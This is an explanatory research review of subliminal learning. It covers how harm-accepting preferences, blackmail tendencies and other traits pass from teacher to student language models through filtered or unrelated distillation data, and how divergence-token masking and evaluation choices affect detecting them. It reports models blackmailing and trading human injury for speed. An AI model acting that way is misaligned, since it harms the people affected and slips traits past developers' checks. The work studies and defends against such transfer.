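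A likely reason is that deleting examples leaves the student without guidance for that kind of situation, so it generalises from the teacher's other responses. Those responses may contain milder versions of the trait that the filter missed. The student may also learn to act like the kind of assistant that would have written them all. Google DeepMind's team could not tell these explanations apart, but date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses in a random mixture, which suggests that many examples each contribute a little.

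Some other traits matched the teacher less closely. The students blackmailed more often than their teachers did but showed less date confusion. Expressions of distress depended much more on the prompts than on which teacher had answered them. The team takes these results as evidence against a simple rule that students copy whatever traits their teachers have.

Filtering can add information about the teacher. In the file-deletion experiment, the keyword filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, depending on the training run, but less than 1% of the control teachers' plans. The choice of surviving prompts could therefore have carried information about the teacher, even though every remaining plan looked harmless. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the trait was also passed on in larger models where the filter kept most of the data.

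### Opposed teachers, ordinary answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a trait could pass between different base models through correct answers to ordinary questions. They trained two teachers from Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, each with a cautious ending and a harm-accepting ending. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury, and the speaker either delays the change until the risk is gone or treats 2% as low enough to proceed. One teacher learned to prefer the cautious endings and the other the harm-accepting ones. During training, Tang and Yen also pushed each teacher's activations towards the ending it was meant to reject, so that it would learn to resist the push.

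ManagerBench makes a model choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. One scenario offers delivery routes that are twice as fast but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%, compared with 50.6% for the unmodified model. Both teachers' scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

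All the teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, about 6,900 in all, and trained three smaller models on the answers. None of the questions concerned safety. The table shows how often each student then avoided harm:

| Student | Untrained | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
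|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 points |

The teachers differ by 31.4 points, so the students' gaps are 48% to 88% as large. The first two gaps come from single training runs and are probably somewhat high. Over three runs, these gaps averaged about 23 points for Qwen2.5 and 20 for Granite.

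The Granite results show that an untrained baseline can be misleading. Granite scored 44.7% on harm avoidance after learning from the unmodified teacher, but more than 16 points lower after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. A before-and-after test would suggest that the harm-accepting teacher was harmless, because Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from it than before. Granite's untrained score was also within a point of the harm-accepting teacher's own score, so $R$ comes out at a nonsensical 4.9. Konig and colleagues' version of $R$ gives 0.65.

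The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to accept property damage when nobody was at risk. They had therefore partly learned a general reluctance to accept losses to get results, which a test with only human-harm scenarios would not have revealed.

### Divergence tokens

To find where the signal was, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the text of an answer up to each position. A token is a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer ranks it first and the other teacher ranks a different token first. About 2% of tokens met this definition, or about 11 in an average answer of roughly 540 tokens.

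Most of the frequent divergence tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words, and none of the forty most frequent for either teacher relates to harm. Whether a token is a divergence token also depends on context. "How" was one in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the other teacher's.

The researchers then trained new students that still read the divergence tokens but did not learn to predict them. For comparison, they excluded the same number of randomly chosen other positions:

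| Excluded from training | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random positions | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Compared with random exclusion, leaving out the divergence tokens removed 28% of the gap for Qwen2.5 and 64% for Granite. Accuracy on new questions did not change significantly. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5 because retraining it on the full data with other random seeds moved its gap by up to 9 points, more than the 7.5 points that the exclusion removed.

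*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier research found a stronger effect in number sequences, where masking divergence tokens removed most of the transfer. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) compared divergence tokens with methods that use gradients to estimate each token's influence on the trait. Divergence tokens were the better guide in most cases, but finding them requires versions of the teacher with other traits, which someone who receives a finished dataset is unlikely to have.

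Blocking one route by which a trait passes to a student may also leave another open. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that students still differed depending on their teacher after the researchers fixed the number values that carried the trait. Some students moved away from their teacher's preference.

### What 98% agreement can hide

Divergence tokens made up about 2% of positions, so the two teachers' top-1 agreement on these answers was at most about 98%. It may have been lower, because the teachers sampled their answers and sometimes wrote a token that was not their own first choice. The definition of a divergence token excludes those positions, even where the two teachers' first choices differ.

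Agreement of about 98% on science answers was thus compatible with a 31-point difference in how often the two models avoided harm. Measuring agreement on the ManagerBench scenarios would have revealed the difference. One teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of them and the other in 56.3%, so they could have made the same choice in at most 68.6%.

A teacher and its student could differ in the same way as these two teachers. The difference would be even harder to notice, because distilled students usually disagree with their teachers for many other reasons. The Qwen3-8B students described earlier matched their Qwen3-32B teacher at about 94% of positions, so they disagreed with it about three times as often as the two opposed teachers disagreed with each other.

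The gap that remained after masking is another reason for caution, because it means students still picked up part of the trait from positions outside the divergence tokens. The two teachers presumably ranked the same token first at most of these positions, but their probabilities could still differ, and those probabilities influenced which words they sampled.

A student can inherit a trait without seeing the teacher's text. In another experiment, Tang and Yen had students write their own answers while a teacher only scored them. When reasoning before its final choice, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher's scores and 35.8% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher's. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) also found that harmful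 tendencies passed on through scores alone, though their teachers and students started from the same model. The training data affected how strongly the student inherited the tendency, while the teacher determined which kinds of task showed it most strongly.

When Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the teachers' answers, students of the harm-avoiding teacher were still more cautious in all nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student. Further training on pairs of safer and less safe responses made students more cautious overall, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified teacher (39.3% against 52.1% for Qwen2.5).

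### Where the trait did not pass on

A second pair of teachers, made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, had much less influence on their students. The teachers differed by 26.8 points, but the gap between their students was about 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not establish why. Granite had shown a clear effect with the Qwen teachers, so the student alone cannot explain its near-zero gap. All the students were trained with LoRA. Whether the effect also appears with full training is worth checking, given what Nief and colleagues found for number sequences.

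The choice of teacher also had no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the two Qwen teachers hardly differed in how often they refused. In one standard test, they complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of the requests. The result does show that a refusal test can miss a large change in how a model weighs harm against other goals.

### Choosing the trait, the judge and the scenario

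Testing for a trait requires choosing it beforehand, and the obvious choice may be wrong. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, saw this with small datasets, where a teacher that loved tigers could produce a student that favoured lions. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference increased most for the teacher's favourite animal in only 2 of 16 cases, compared with 14 of 16 with 40,000 examples. A small pilot run may therefore reveal the wrong trait or no trait at all.

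*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing defences against trait transfer, such as masking divergence tokens, also require the developer to know which trait to block.

Many traits also need a judge, often another language model, to decide whether a response shows them. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of innocent responses and misses a share $m$ of real cases. A model with a true rate of $s$ then gets a score of

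$$f + (1-f-m)\,s$$

The constant $f$ cancels in each of the transfer ratio's differences, and the factor $(1-f-m)$ cancels when one difference is divided by the other, so a judge that makes the same errors on every model leaves $R$ unchanged. A judge that treats the models differently distorts the ratio, for example by missing threats that a small student words clumsily. Dong, Liu and colleagues had both language models and people judge responses from students of a teacher prompted to be evil. After 40,000 training examples, the language models rated 33.7% of the responses unsafe and the people rated 38.0% unsafe. For the control student, the figures were 2.0% and 3.3%.

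The wording of the test can matter more than the judge. When asked for an immediate answer on ManagerBench, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 17% of scenarios and the untrained Granite in 33%. When asked to reason first, they scored 35% and 24%, which reverses their order. All three models in a transfer ratio therefore need the same prompt, and a result is more convincing if it holds under several prompts.

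Scoring rules matter most for small students, which produce more unusable answers. ManagerBench counts an unreadable answer as a failure to avoid harm, whereas the blackmail scenario counts gibberish as not blackmailing. A student too weak for either task would look dangerous on the first test and safe on the second, so the evaluator should report the share of usable answers alongside the trait score.
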